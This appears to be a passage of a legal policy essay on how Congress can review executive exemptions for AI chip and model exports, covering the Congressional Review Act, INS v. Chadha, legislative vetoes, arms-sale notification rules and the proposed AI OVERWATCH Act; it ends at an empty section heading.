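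The unpublished August framework for reviewing models is a better candidate for review under the Act. Agencies wrote it, and its terms apply to every developer with a qualifying model. GAO has also classified some informal expectations as rules, including Federal Reserve letters that led banks to change their internal operations. A member of Congress could ask GAO whether the framework is a rule. The White House could answer that a voluntary program changes nobody's rights, and GAO would need a copy of the framework, which officials did not let companies photograph.

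Congress had reasons to exclude individual cases from the Act. A license often depends on technical or classified facts about one applicant, and ten hours of Senate debate is a poor way to examine them. But most exemptions are also individual decisions, where favoritism is easiest to hide.

### The press release on the AI Diffusion Rule

The question of what the Act covers arose when Commerce suspended its main rule on AI exports. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world, with some exceptions. It also required licenses for the first time to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind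 the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

Commerce did not send the press release to Congress. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the Act required Commerce to do so. GAO has no formal power to settle such questions, but Congress has come to rely on it. When GAO finds that an unsubmitted action is a rule, Congress treats publication of the opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule (Brannon and Carey 2024, *The Congressional Review Act*).

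GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, agreed with Commerce that the rescission announced in the press release was only a plan, because the department had not yet taken the steps to repeal the rule. But it concluded that the non-enforcement policy in the same press release was already a rule, because the policy applied to every regulated company, had future effect and was final. GAO considered it final because Commerce had not invited comments or described it as a draft.

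Commerce objected that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO had accepted that argument in 2024, when it found that the Education Department's year-long grace period for student-loan borrowers was outside the Act because borrowers still owed their payments and penalties would resume afterward. Commerce had gone further by suspending the AI Diffusion Rule for everyone with no end date. GAO also pointed to Commerce's own statement that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". The student-loan decision suggests that Commerce would have had a stronger case if it had announced a six-month grace period and insisted that the license requirement remained in force.

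ECRA exempts Commerce's export-control work from most of the APA, including the section that defines a rule. Because the CRA takes its definition from that section, a lawyer could argue that no export control is a "rule" under the CRA. GAO applied the definition without addressing this argument, which does not appear in its summary of Commerce's objections. GAO's approach is probably right, since the CRA uses the definition for its own purposes and ECRA does not exempt export controls from the CRA. BIS also sends its export rules to Congress in practice. In March 2026, Warren and other senators introduced *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) to cancel one of them, a one-year suspension of tighter controls on companies affiliated with listed foreign firms. The resolution reached the Senate calendar on April 30. A future Commerce Department could still raise the argument about the definition. GAO also cited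 the APA's public-comment procedure when it described the steps Commerce would need to take to rescind the rule, although ECRA generally lets BIS skip that procedure.

The opinion had little practical effect. Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18, which can open the fast track in the Senate, but by early September neither house had voted on the press release. Even a successful resolution would only have cancelled the blanket policy. It could not have forced Commerce to bring any enforcement cases, and officials could have kept overlooking violations one company at a time.

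Commerce had come close to giving Congress a formal rescission to vote on. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). On May 31, less than three weeks after GAO's opinion, Commerce issued guidance that sales of high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a license. The think tank FDD (2026) took this as a sign that American firms had been making such sales without one. A July document from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) pointed out that the promised replacement rule had still not appeared. It argued that suspending the AI Diffusion Rule had also weakened a related rule meant to keep Huawei from getting advanced chips through foundries such as TSMC.

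The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue violations of ECRA. A company that shipped chips in reliance on the press release would have a good defense, but a later administration could still bring a case against it.

### The votes on California's waivers

In 2025 Congress used the CRA against individual exemptions. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own vehicle emission standards, but lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waive that ban for California. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2023) had concluded that one such waiver notice was not a rule under the CRA, so Biden's EPA did not submit its waivers to Congress.

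Trump's EPA submitted three California waivers to Congress in February 2025. GAO told members of Congress in a March 6 letter that its earlier reasoning still held and that a waiver was an order. The White House budget office, OMB (2025), answered that GAO had only an informal advisory role and quoted a former GAO general counsel who had told the Senate the same. In early April the Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on their own rules, agreed with GAO. Legal Planet's *Senate Parliamentarian Confirms that California Waivers Are Not Subject* (2025) argued that this made cancellation under the Act much less likely.

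The House passed the three resolutions on April 30 and May 1. On May 21 the Senate decided in a series of procedural votes that the waivers counted as rules, and it passed the resolutions the next day. Trump signed them on June 12. The Regulatory Review calls this a violation of the Act. Buschbacher and Conde defend the opposite view in *Congress Has the Authority to Review EPA "Waivers"* and describe the line between rules and individual decisions as often fuzzy. Their point has some merit, because a waiver addressed to California also determines which cars manufacturers may sell there. California sued, and a brief in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency* accuses EPA of reclassifying orders that were already in effect. The suit was still pending at the end of 2025.

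Since then EPA has submitted six more waivers, some dating back to 2009, and the Senate listed a resolution against one of them for floor action on December 2, 2026, according to Newsroom America. Congress also cancelled a Biden-era order limiting mining near Minnesota's Boundary Waters, again after the agency submitted it late. GAO issued no opinion in that case.

The waiver votes show that a Senate majority can apply the Act to an order. An AI exemption for one lab is no more individual than an emissions waiver for one state. But in each of these cases, a new administration submitted its predecessor's decision to Congress, and a president who opposed the decision signed the resolution. Congress should not expect a sitting president to submit their own exemption or sign a resolution cancelling it.

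A new administration would often need the Act less to undo an AI exemption than EPA needed it to undo the waivers. Legal Planet considered EPA's other ways of revoking the waivers legally weak, whereas a Commerce secretary who objects to a predecessor's exemption letter can usually replace it with another. Disapproval by Congress would add permanence, because the bar on substantially similar rules would also bind later administrations.

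### One exemption in three forms

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, BIS adopts the hypothetical exemption described earlier, for labs that verify their users' identities and whose models resist a set of attempts to get around their safeguards.

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the exemption as a rule, it sends Congress a copy the same day. Starting March 21, a group of 30 senators can take a resolution to overturn the rule out of committee, and the Senate has until about the summer to vote. BIS eased its policy on some chip exports to China through a published rule in January 2026. The Act applies even if BIS designs the test so that only Lab A can pass, provided the text names no one. A rule that does name a company is harder to classify. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that in July 2026 BIS issued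 a rule giving G42, a company controlled by the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced American AI technology without licenses. The Government Accountability Office might call such a rule particular to G42 and therefore exempt from the Act. A senator could reply that it changes the obligations of every American company that sells to G42.

BIS could instead post guidance on its website saying that it will not require licenses when verified users get access to models that pass the test. Such guidance is a rule under the Act because it applies to every lab. GAO (2025) reached that result in December 2025 for a Commerce notice on broadband grants, partly because the notice affected all eligible recipients, as StateScoop reported. But agencies often do not submit guidance, so a member of Congress has to notice it and ask GAO for an opinion. The opinion on the AI Diffusion Rule came 174 days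 after Warren's request. At that pace, a request on April 1 would produce an opinion on September 22. The fast track would open only after that, by which time labs would have used the exemption for more than six months.

If BIS writes privately to Lab A, the Act does not require it to tell Congress anything. A senator who learned of the letter could ask GAO about it, and GAO would probably answer as it did on the first California waiver. The senator would have a better argument if BIS had sent the same letter to 20 labs, because identical letters would suggest a general policy that did not depend on each lab's circumstances.

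Because the three versions could have the same effect on Lab A, officials who want to avoid congressional review have a reason to choose the letter. Larkin's proposed amendments would let Congress cancel several rules in one resolution and let courts enforce the duty to submit rules, but they would not remove that reason.

### A president who defends the exemption

Once Democrats control both houses in January 2027, they can bring disapproval resolutions to a vote in the House as well as the Senate. Some attempts came close even under Republican control. In June 2026 the Senate voted 46–48 against taking up a resolution on a Trump rule that limited immigration appeals (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Blocks Move to Change Trump Immigration Review Board Rule*, 2026). A resolution against a health department policy that reduced public comment failed on a 50–50 vote, with three Republicans in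 favor.

If the new Congress votes in May 2027 to cancel the published version of the hypothetical exemption and Trump vetoes the resolution, the exemption will almost certainly survive. Republican majorities in both houses faced the same problem in 2015 and 2016, when Obama vetoed all five resolutions they sent him. The lookback will give the new Congress another chance to cancel rules that agencies submitted late in 2026, but Trump would still have to sign resolutions against his own agencies' rules.

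A failed attempt can also use up Congress's only chance to cancel a rule under the Act, as The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) points out. By September 2026 Democrats had obtained ten GAO opinions on unsubmitted actions of the current Trump administration, and GAO concluded that seven of the actions were rules. Each of those seven opinions started a review period that would end while Trump could still veto a resolution cancelling the rule. The essay advises the opposition to ask GAO only when its own party holds the presidency and both houses. Congress can still cancel an unsubmitted rule years later, as it did in 2018 with auto lending guidance from 2013.

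That advice suits land-use plans and emission standards, which last for decades, but it suits AI exemptions badly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. By 2029, an exemption from 2027 would probably cover models their developers had long since replaced, but the favored lab would keep any advantage it had gained over its competitors. Democrats who want to contest such an exemption while it matters may do better to force the vote in 2027 and accept the veto, since a later president could revoke the exemption without using the Act.

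## The legislative veto and the Supreme Court's ruling in INS v. Chadha

Between 1932 and 1983, Congress could cancel many executive decisions without the president's signature. It used the legislative veto, a statutory clause that let one house, both houses or a single committee cancel an action taken under the statute. With such a clause in an export law, a simple majority of the House could have ended an exemption for a favored AI lab. The Supreme Court ended this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and Congress later adopted replacements, including the Congressional Review Act.

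### A trade of power for control

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces the legislative veto to 1932, when President Herbert Hoover wanted authority to reorganize the government during the Depression. In return, he offered to let Congress review his plans, and Congress gave each house the power to reject them. Over the following decades, presidents submitted 115 reorganization plans and Congress rejected 23.

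The legislative veto suited both presidents and Congress. Presidents received broad powers that Congress might otherwise have refused them. Congress didn't have to foresee every case when it wrote a law, and it could overturn one bad decision without repealing the whole power. Louis Fisher's *The Legislative Veto* (1993) describes the bargain as delegation on the condition that Congress could control executive decisions without passing another law. Presidents still had doubts. Franklin Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act of 1941 while privately believing that its veto clause was unconstitutional. By 1975 Congress had written 295 veto-type procedures into 196 statutes.

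Some of these clauses covered decisions similar to today's AI permissions. A 1974 defense law let Congress reject applications to export defense goods and technology by concurrent resolution, a measure that passes both houses but does not go to the president. Other laws had such clauses for arms sales, nuclear exports and the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions. If the 1974 clause were still enforceable and covered AI chips, simple majorities in both houses could block a license to sell them to China over the president's objection.

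### Jagdish Chadha's exemption

INS v. Chadha, the case that ended the legislative veto, concerned one person's exemption from deportation. Before 1940, an immigrant facing mandatory deportation could stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a law for a named individual. One congressman complained in 1937 that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without finishing any. In 1940 Congress let the attorney general suspend deportations but kept the power to veto each suspension. From 1952, either house alone could veto suspensions in cases like Chadha's.

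Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that he met the statute's conditions for suspending deportation, which were seven years' residence, good moral character, and extreme hardship if deported. The judge granted the suspension, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) reported the decision to Congress.

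Congress had until its 1975 session ended on December 19 to object. On December 12, Representative Joshua Eilberg, who chaired the House subcommittee on immigration, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others from the 340 cases his committee had reviewed. The House passed it four days later without debate or a recorded vote, before the text was printed. Eilberg told members only that the committee thought the six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. Members may not have understood what they were voting for. A year earlier, Eilberg had assured a colleague that a similar resolution confirmed what the attorney general intended, when it overruled him.

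The resolution did not go to the Senate or the president. The INS ordered Chadha's deportation but agreed with him in court that the veto was unconstitutional, so the House and Senate sent their own lawyers to defend the veto. A federal appeals court ruled for Chadha in 1980, and the Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two on June 23, 1983.

### The majority, Powell and White

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, started from two requirements in Article I of the Constitution. For a bill to become law, both houses must pass it (bicameralism), and Congress must present it to the president to sign or veto (presentment). Congress can do some things without meeting these requirements, such as setting its own rules, so Burger asked whether the vote on Chadha was legislative. He concluded that it was, because it altered the "legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside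 Congress. Before the vote Chadha could stay in the country, and afterward the attorney general had to deport him. Without the veto clause, Congress could have produced that result only by passing a law, if at all.

Burger also noted that the Constitution lists the cases in which one house may act alone with binding effect. The House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties. Cancelling an immigration decision is not among them. He assumed that the veto was useful but held that this did not make it constitutional. Once Congress has delegated a power, it must accept how the executive uses that power until Congress changes the law. Two weeks later the justices affirmed a ruling against a two-house veto over the Federal Trade Commission, which extended the principle to concurrent resolutions and independent agencies.

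Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority had gone further than the case required. He argued that the House had done the work of a court or an agency by deciding that six named people failed a legal test. Chadha had no hearing or right to a lawyer before the House, and no fixed rules bound the members who voted against him. Powell added that legislators are most accountable when they make general rules. His approach would have left open whether Congress could keep its vetoes over general regulations.

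Justice Byron White argued in dissent that without the veto, Congress must either write impossibly detailed statutes or hand its power to the agencies. He pointed out that agencies already issue binding rules that neither house has voted on. The Court had also upheld laws that let farmers veto marketing orders, so under the majority's reasoning, Congress could give a veto to farmers but not keep one for itself.

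White argued that Chadha had been deportable all along, and that the attorney general's suspension was only a proposal to change that. The proposal would succeed if the attorney general, the House and the Senate all accepted it, just as a private bill needed the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. The House's objection therefore left Chadha's legal status unchanged. Burger answered that Congress cannot approve something by staying silent, because the Constitution requires both houses to act and to present the measure to the president.

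The disagreement is about whether an exemption has legal force before Congress reviews it. If it does, a vote against it takes something away from its holder, but if it is only a proposal, one house can withhold consent without taking anything away. Congress can still write a statute that treats exemptions as proposals, as long as it approves them by passing a law.

Postell (2026) argues that the Supreme Court should overrule *Chadha* if it is unwilling to revive strict limits on how much power Congress may delegate. Overruling it would let Congress delegate broad power while keeping a veto over how that power is used, as it did before the ruling. But anyone drafting an AI bill today has to assume that *Chadha* stands.

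### Why the case fits AI exemptions

Chadha's suspension of deportation had the same parts as the June 2026 exemption for Mythos 5: a general restriction, an official with discretion to lift it, and a named beneficiary. If the Export Control Reform Act contained a one-house veto, the House could vote to strike one hospital group from the list of approved organizations in Annex A. The group would then need a license to give its foreign engineers access to the model. The vote would change the group's legal position, as the 1975 resolution changed Chadha's. Powell would have objected as well, because the House would have judged a single applicant.

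The old immigration law was stricter than the export regime in that it set out the conditions for relief, while Commerce published no criteria for Annex A. The law also required the attorney general to send Congress the facts and reasons for each suspension, and that duty survived the ruling.

Congress could also use its veto only to cancel a suspension of deportation, not to grant one. A person whom the attorney general had refused had to go to court instead. A congressional review of AI exemptions would have the same limit. It could stop officials from favoring a friendly lab, but if they denied an exemption to a company that had criticized them, Congress would have nothing to review. Congress could help that company only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

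### Who kept the power after the veto fell

When a court strikes down part of a statute, it has to decide whether the rest survives, a question lawyers call severability. In Chadha's case, the justices could strike down only the House's veto or also the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. If they had struck down both, Chadha would still have faced deportation.

The majority struck down only the veto. The immigration act contained a clause preserving the rest of the law if any part proved invalid, and Burger doubted that Congress would have gone back to private bills without the veto. Justice William Rehnquist, joined by White, objected that Congress had never been willing to give the executive this power without keeping the last word. The history supports him, since the Justice Department asked in 1947 for authority to cancel deportations without congressional review, and Congress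 tightened its control the next year.

In *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a statute can survive the loss of its legislative veto if the rest of the law would still work as Congress intended. The justices acknowledged that losing a veto shifts power from Congress to the executive, and told courts to weigh how much the veto had mattered in the original bargain. They upheld the rest of the airline law before them, and lower courts have usually done the same. The D.C. Circuit (1987), a federal appeals court, however, struck down the president's power to defer spending subject to a one-house veto, concluding that the power could not stand without the veto. The Reagan administration had been using deferrals to pursue its own policies. Congress confirmed the result by statute that year.

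In most cases, then, the executive kept a power after the condition Congress had attached to it disappeared. Congress can guard against this with a clause that ends the power if a court strikes down the condition. In 1986 it put two Washington airports under a new authority and gave a review board of nine members of Congress a veto over the authority's major decisions. The same law barred the authority from making those decisions if a court kept the board from operating. The Supreme Court struck down the board in 1991, and Congress had to rewrite the arrangement. An AI statute could likewise end the power to grant new exemptions if a court invalidates Congress's review of them. Even applicants with a good case would then be unable to get an exemption.

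### Committee approval by agreement

Congress kept writing legislative vetoes into law after the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) counts more than 400 new ones, most requiring a committee's approval. A later survey found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013, though it apparently recounted clauses in annual spending laws each time Congress renewed them. The 2026 appropriations act still requires both Appropriations Committees to approve certain charges.

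Presidents often sign these bills and object to the clauses in a signing statement, a written comment on how they interpret the new law. Ronald Reagan did so in 1984 over seven committee-approval clauses in a spending bill, and implied that his administration would treat them as having no legal effect. The House Appropriations Committee then threatened to repeal both its own veto over NASA's spending and NASA's authority to exceed its program spending caps, which would have meant that NASA needed a new law for every overrun.

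NASA's administrator, James Beggs, proposed a compromise in which Congress would move the caps from the statute into a non-binding explanatory document, and NASA would promise not to exceed them without the committees' approval. The committees gave up a legal power they could no longer enforce but kept control in practice. The Defense Department similarly requests approval from the relevant committees on a standard form and waits for their letters before moving money within its accounts.

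Courts have accepted agencies' voluntary deference to congressional committees. In 1984 a federal appeals court upheld the General Services Administration's practice of holding back a sale of surplus property when a committee objected, because the agency was choosing to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* argues that committee vetoes "still work".

Agreements to seek committee approval would probably work less well for AI exemptions. NASA and the Pentagon honor them because they need flexibility in spending money that the same committees provide every year. BIS also depends on annual funding, but it needs almost no money to write a letter exempting one lab. A Commerce secretary acting at the White House's request has less to gain from pleasing a subcommittee than a NASA administrator with a project over budget. Committee approval is also largely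 hidden from the public, so a chair could use it to help a company in their home district.

### Lawful substitutes and their defaults

Four kinds of clause remain available to Congress. Each has a different result if Congress does nothing.

| Clause | If Congress does nothing | What changes that result |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval by joint resolution | The exemption stands | A resolution signed by the president, or two-thirds of both houses |
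| Report-and-wait | The exemption takes effect when the wait ends | An ordinary law, subject to veto |
| Expiry date | The power, or the exemption, ends on that date | A new law or, if the statute allows it, a new exemption |
| Required approval | The exemption never takes effect, or lapses | A joint resolution that both houses pass and the president signs |

In 1985 Congress replaced its vetoes over national emergencies and export controls with joint resolutions of disapproval. The wording changed very little, but the president could now veto Congress's objection. The Congressional Review Act also lets executive action stand unless Congress enacts a disapproval, as do the review of arms sales and the pending AI OVERWATCH Act. Disapproval rarely succeeds unless the presidency has changed hands, though the Congressional Research Service notes that a president may also decide that a veto would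 do too much political damage.

Under a **report-and-wait** provision, an agency must tell Congress what it plans to do and then wait a fixed period before acting. Burger cited this approach with approval. In 1973 Congress used such a period to pass a law halting proposed rules of evidence for the federal courts, and it later revised the rules. White thought report-and-wait was a poor substitute for the legislative veto because Congress must still pass a law to stop the agency.

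The length of the wait also matters legally. After losing the 1991 case, Congress gave the airport review board the power to delay decisions by making recommendations, and an appeals court struck that down too. Other appeals courts have upheld an automatic pause on government contracts while GAO considers a losing bidder's protest, partly because the agency can override the pause when the need is urgent. A 30-day wait written into an AI statute would therefore be safer than one that a committee could extend at will.

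Congress can put an end date on the power to grant exemptions, or on each exemption. In 1787, James Madison suggested that where lawmakers had doubts about a law, they could limit its duration so that it needed renewal instead of repeal. But expiry dates can become a formality if Congress keeps extending them in larger bills, as it did with the Defense Production Act this autumn. If only the exemption expires, officials can issue it again unless the statute forbids that.

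Requiring congressional approval gives Congress the most control, but it is the hardest check to operate. In 1984 Congress replaced its one-house veto over reorganization plans with a requirement that both houses approve each plan by joint resolution, so either house could defeat a plan by not voting on it. The Reagan administration apparently found the procedure so burdensome that it let the authority lapse.

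Starting in 1948, Congress required both houses to approve each suspension of deportation. Within a year, the House Judiciary Committee reported that the system was "not workable" because the attorney general was sending thousands of cases annually. The committee recommended the one-house veto that the House later used to overturn Chadha's suspension of deportation.

### The same AI exemption under two defaults

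Suppose that on March 1, 2027, BIS exempts Lab A by name from the license requirement for its newest model, and the statute gives Congress 60 days to respond.

Under a disapproval clause, the exemption continues after April 30 if Congress does nothing. It also survives if 60 percent of each house votes to cancel it and the president vetoes the resolution, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

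Under an approval clause, the exemption ends on April 30 unless both houses pass a resolution approving it, which the president will sign. The same 60 percent can now end Lab A's exemption by voting against the resolution. The leaders of either house can also end it by never holding a vote, unless the statute requires one.

The approval clause makes the president's side, rather than its opponents, find the votes, but it also shifts some of the opportunity for favoritism to Congress. A House majority could let an exemption lapse because it disliked the lab's owner, without having to give a reason. A sound exemption could also lapse because Congress was busy with the budget.

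Republicans have repeatedly proposed the REINS Act, which would require Congress to approve every major regulation before it takes effect. Critics call that a one-house veto under another name, because either house could kill a rule by refusing to vote. Defenders answer that approval would come through a joint resolution, as *Chadha* requires, and that agencies would lose the power to issue major rules on their own. Courts have not settled the constitutional question because Congress has never enacted the bill. For AI exemptions, it would be safer to let BIS grant only 60-day exemptions from the start, so that Lab A would have no right beyond April 30 for either house to take away.

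The remaining difficulty is the number of decisions. BIS would handle far fewer frontier model cases than the attorney general handled deportation cases, but officials can add names to a list like Annex A every week, and Congress cannot vote on each one. Congress could instead require its own approval of the criteria for listing and leave BIS to apply them to individual organizations.

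## Advance notice, disapproval votes and informal pressure from Congress

The Congressional Review Act does not cover decisions about named companies, but since the 1970s the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) has required the president to notify Congress of individual arms sales. The AECA combines a waiting period with a disapproval vote, so members can object before a sale goes through. Lawmakers from both parties now want to apply the same method to AI chips.

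### Thirty days' notice of an arms sale

American weapons reach foreign buyers mainly through sales by the US government to other governments, or through direct sales by manufacturers with State Department licenses. In either case the president must formally notify the Speaker of the House and the foreign affairs committees of both houses before completing a large sale. Most sales require 30 calendar days' notice, but sales to NATO, its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand require 15.

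The duty to notify Congress begins at $14 million for major defense equipment and $50 million for other defense goods and services, with higher thresholds for close allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) notes that the review period continues during a recess, so an administration can send a notice while members are away.

During the wait, Congress can forbid the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. The Senate has a fast track for this. Its Foreign Relations Committee gets ten days to report on a resolution, after which a senator who supports it can move to take it out of the committee. The Senate then debates for at most ten hours, without amendments, and can pass the resolution by a simple majority. In the House, a resolution gets priority only if the Foreign Affairs Committee reports it. The AECA gives other representatives no way to force a resolution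 out of the committee, so the committee can block it by not reporting it.

The president can skip the wait by declaring that an emergency requires an immediate sale for national security. The president must justify the declaration in detail, but nobody has to approve it. Presidents of both parties have used this waiver. President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, invoked it for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and for Israel in 2023.

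Congress can also pass an ordinary law blocking a sale at any time until delivery. However, cancelling a contract the government has already signed can damage relations with the buyer and leave the United States owing money.

BIS must already notify Congress before it issues certain licenses to export semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more.

### About 300 resolutions and no blocked sale

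*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) counts about 300 resolutions that members of Congress have introduced against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 274 of them up to May 2022. Of these, 172 were concurrent resolutions, which did not go to the president. Congress switched the AECA to joint resolutions in 1986 because of the *Chadha* ruling. Only one resolution on the list became law, in 1985, and it led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

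Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale by a disapproval vote in 1986, when Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia Sidewinder, Harpoon and Stinger missiles. The Senate voted 73–22 and the House 356–62 for a resolution disapproving the sale, and Reagan vetoed it. On the day of the veto, he told the Senate majority leader, Robert Dole, that he would drop the Stingers, the most controversial part of the package. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66–34, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead.

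Congress lost that vote but removed one of the three weapons. It had won concessions in a similar way in 1981, when the House voted 301–111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. Reagan gave the Senate written commitments about the sale, and the Senate rejected the resolution to block it by 52 votes to 48. Congress later passed a law requiring the president to certify, before the aircraft were delivered, that the commitments had been met.

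The AECA therefore has more effect than the number of blocked sales suggests. The Congressional Research Service concludes that congressional opposition has changed the timing and contents of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. The size of this deterrent effect is uncertain because nobody can count the sales that presidents never proposed.

### Confidential previews and holds

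Most of the bargaining takes place before the 30 days begin. In a February 1976 letter, the Defense Department promised to send Congress classified previews of planned sales. The State Department has run the current version, called tiered review, since 2012. The department tells the two committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer.

Committee staff use this time to ask for classified briefings and examine who will receive the weapons. A chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) who has serious concerns can place a hold, which is a request that the State Department not go ahead. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify" a sale under a hold. Officials then negotiate with the member, who may settle for changes to the sale.

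No statute requires any of this. Khawam argues that the practice lasts because both branches gain from it. The executive avoids a public fight that could embarrass the buyer, and gives Congress less reason to write stricter laws. Committees get a say in sales without winning a floor vote, and 30 days is too short for them to evaluate a complicated deal. A hold also gives the minority party some influence, which it lacks in most other parts of the process.

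In May 2019 the Trump administration went around Congress when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency and pushed through 22 pending arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 on June 20, and the House passed three of them on July 17. Trump vetoed those three, and on July 29 the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver, but Congress left it in the law.

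In February 2025 the administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold. It did not have to declare an emergency, because a hold has no legal force. Under the Arms Export Control Act, Congress could block the sales only by passing another joint resolution. Congress could not make holds binding by law, because a committee veto would be unconstitutional under *Chadha*.

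Both cases involved sales that the president strongly wanted. Holds work best when the White House does not want a sale enough to accept political damage for it, so they might work less well against a permission for a favored AI company.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

The executive can change its policy on chip sales to China without giving Congress notice comparable to what the AECA requires. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below the limits in American export controls. The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later. In December 2025 it announced that it would also allow sales of the much more powerful Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X.

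In January 2026 BIS put the December decision into a rule. Applications to sell these two chips to China had faced a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would normally refuse them. The rule replaced this with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers check who is using the chips, to keep them from the military. Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half its US sales. Khawam calculates that this cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

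The Treasury also collects a 25 percent tariff on the covered chips that end up in China. Critics question whether the tariff is legal. The tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it is supposed to judge on national security grounds.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, defended the policy by arguing that restrictions help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers take over the market. In this view, the United States keeps more leverage if Chinese companies depend on American chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, answered that officials would struggle to verify the certifications because once chips are inside China, buyers can move them.

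China also limited the policy's effect. Beijing told companies not to buy the H20, then asked large technology firms to pause H200 orders before granting some conditional approvals. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200 chips in China by December 2026, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

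### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. His committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a companion bill in April with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators.

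The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data center chips into two tiers, mainly by total processing performance, a measure of computing power that BIS already uses. "Covered" chips generally score at least 4,800. "Restricted" chips score at least 21,000, which includes Nvidia's Blackwell line. A chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, is restricted even at the lower score, so Nvidia could not design another chip like the H20 to stay under the limit.

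The bill applies to buyers based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other arms-embargoed country that the secretary of state adds. It also applies to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

| Type of sale | What BIS must do | What Congress can do |
|---|---|---|
| Covered chips, such as the H200, to a country of concern | Send the committees the proposed license and wait 30 days | Pass a law to stop the license |
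| Restricted chips, such as Blackwell, to a country of concern | Deny every application | Change the ban by law |
| Covered chips that a trusted American company owns and controls in most other countries | Approve the company; individual shipments need no license under the main chip controls | Nothing specific to the company |

For covered chips, BIS must give the committees the quantity, the final user and every license condition. It must certify that the sale will not harm national security, the supply of chips to American buyers or the US lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power. It must also certify that it has no information that the buyer has supported or will support the military or intelligence services of a country of concern. BIS would find that hard to certify honestly for a company such as Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

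The wait becomes 60 days for any notice sent between July 10 and September 7. BIS could not issue a license it submitted on July 10 until September 8, when members are normally back from their summer recess. The longer wait fixes a weakness in the AECA.

The House and Senate versions differ on how Congress could block a license during the wait. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* describes a joint resolution of disapproval, as in the arms law. The Senate bill requires the notice and the wait but contains no disapproval procedure, so opponents of a license would need to pass an ordinary bill, which usually takes 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The president could veto either measure.

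Neither tier has an emergency waiver. Khawam considers this defensible because the bill covers only adversaries, and it is hard to imagine an emergency that requires sending advanced chips to China or Russia.

The bill would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips and make BIS deny all new applications until 14 days after the administration submits a national strategy for winning the AI race. The executive would therefore have to act before licensing could resume. The chip thresholds would then stay fixed for at least 24 months.

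The exemption for trusted companies is meant to help American cloud providers build data centers abroad. BIS would have to ask for public comment and publish standards within 90 days. To qualify, a company would need strong security and customer checks, annual audits or attestations, and no more than 10 percent ownership from countries of concern. It would also have to keep most of its computing power in the United States.

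These terms are clearer than those Commerce gave the organizations it left out of Annex A in June 2026. A rejected cloud provider could compare its record with published standards. But the bill gives the provider no specific right of appeal and does not require BIS to tell Congress which companies it approved or refused. One of the standards, a preference for chips from factories that support the "revival" of American manufacturing, is vague enough to let officials favor a company.

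### The defense bill in December 2026

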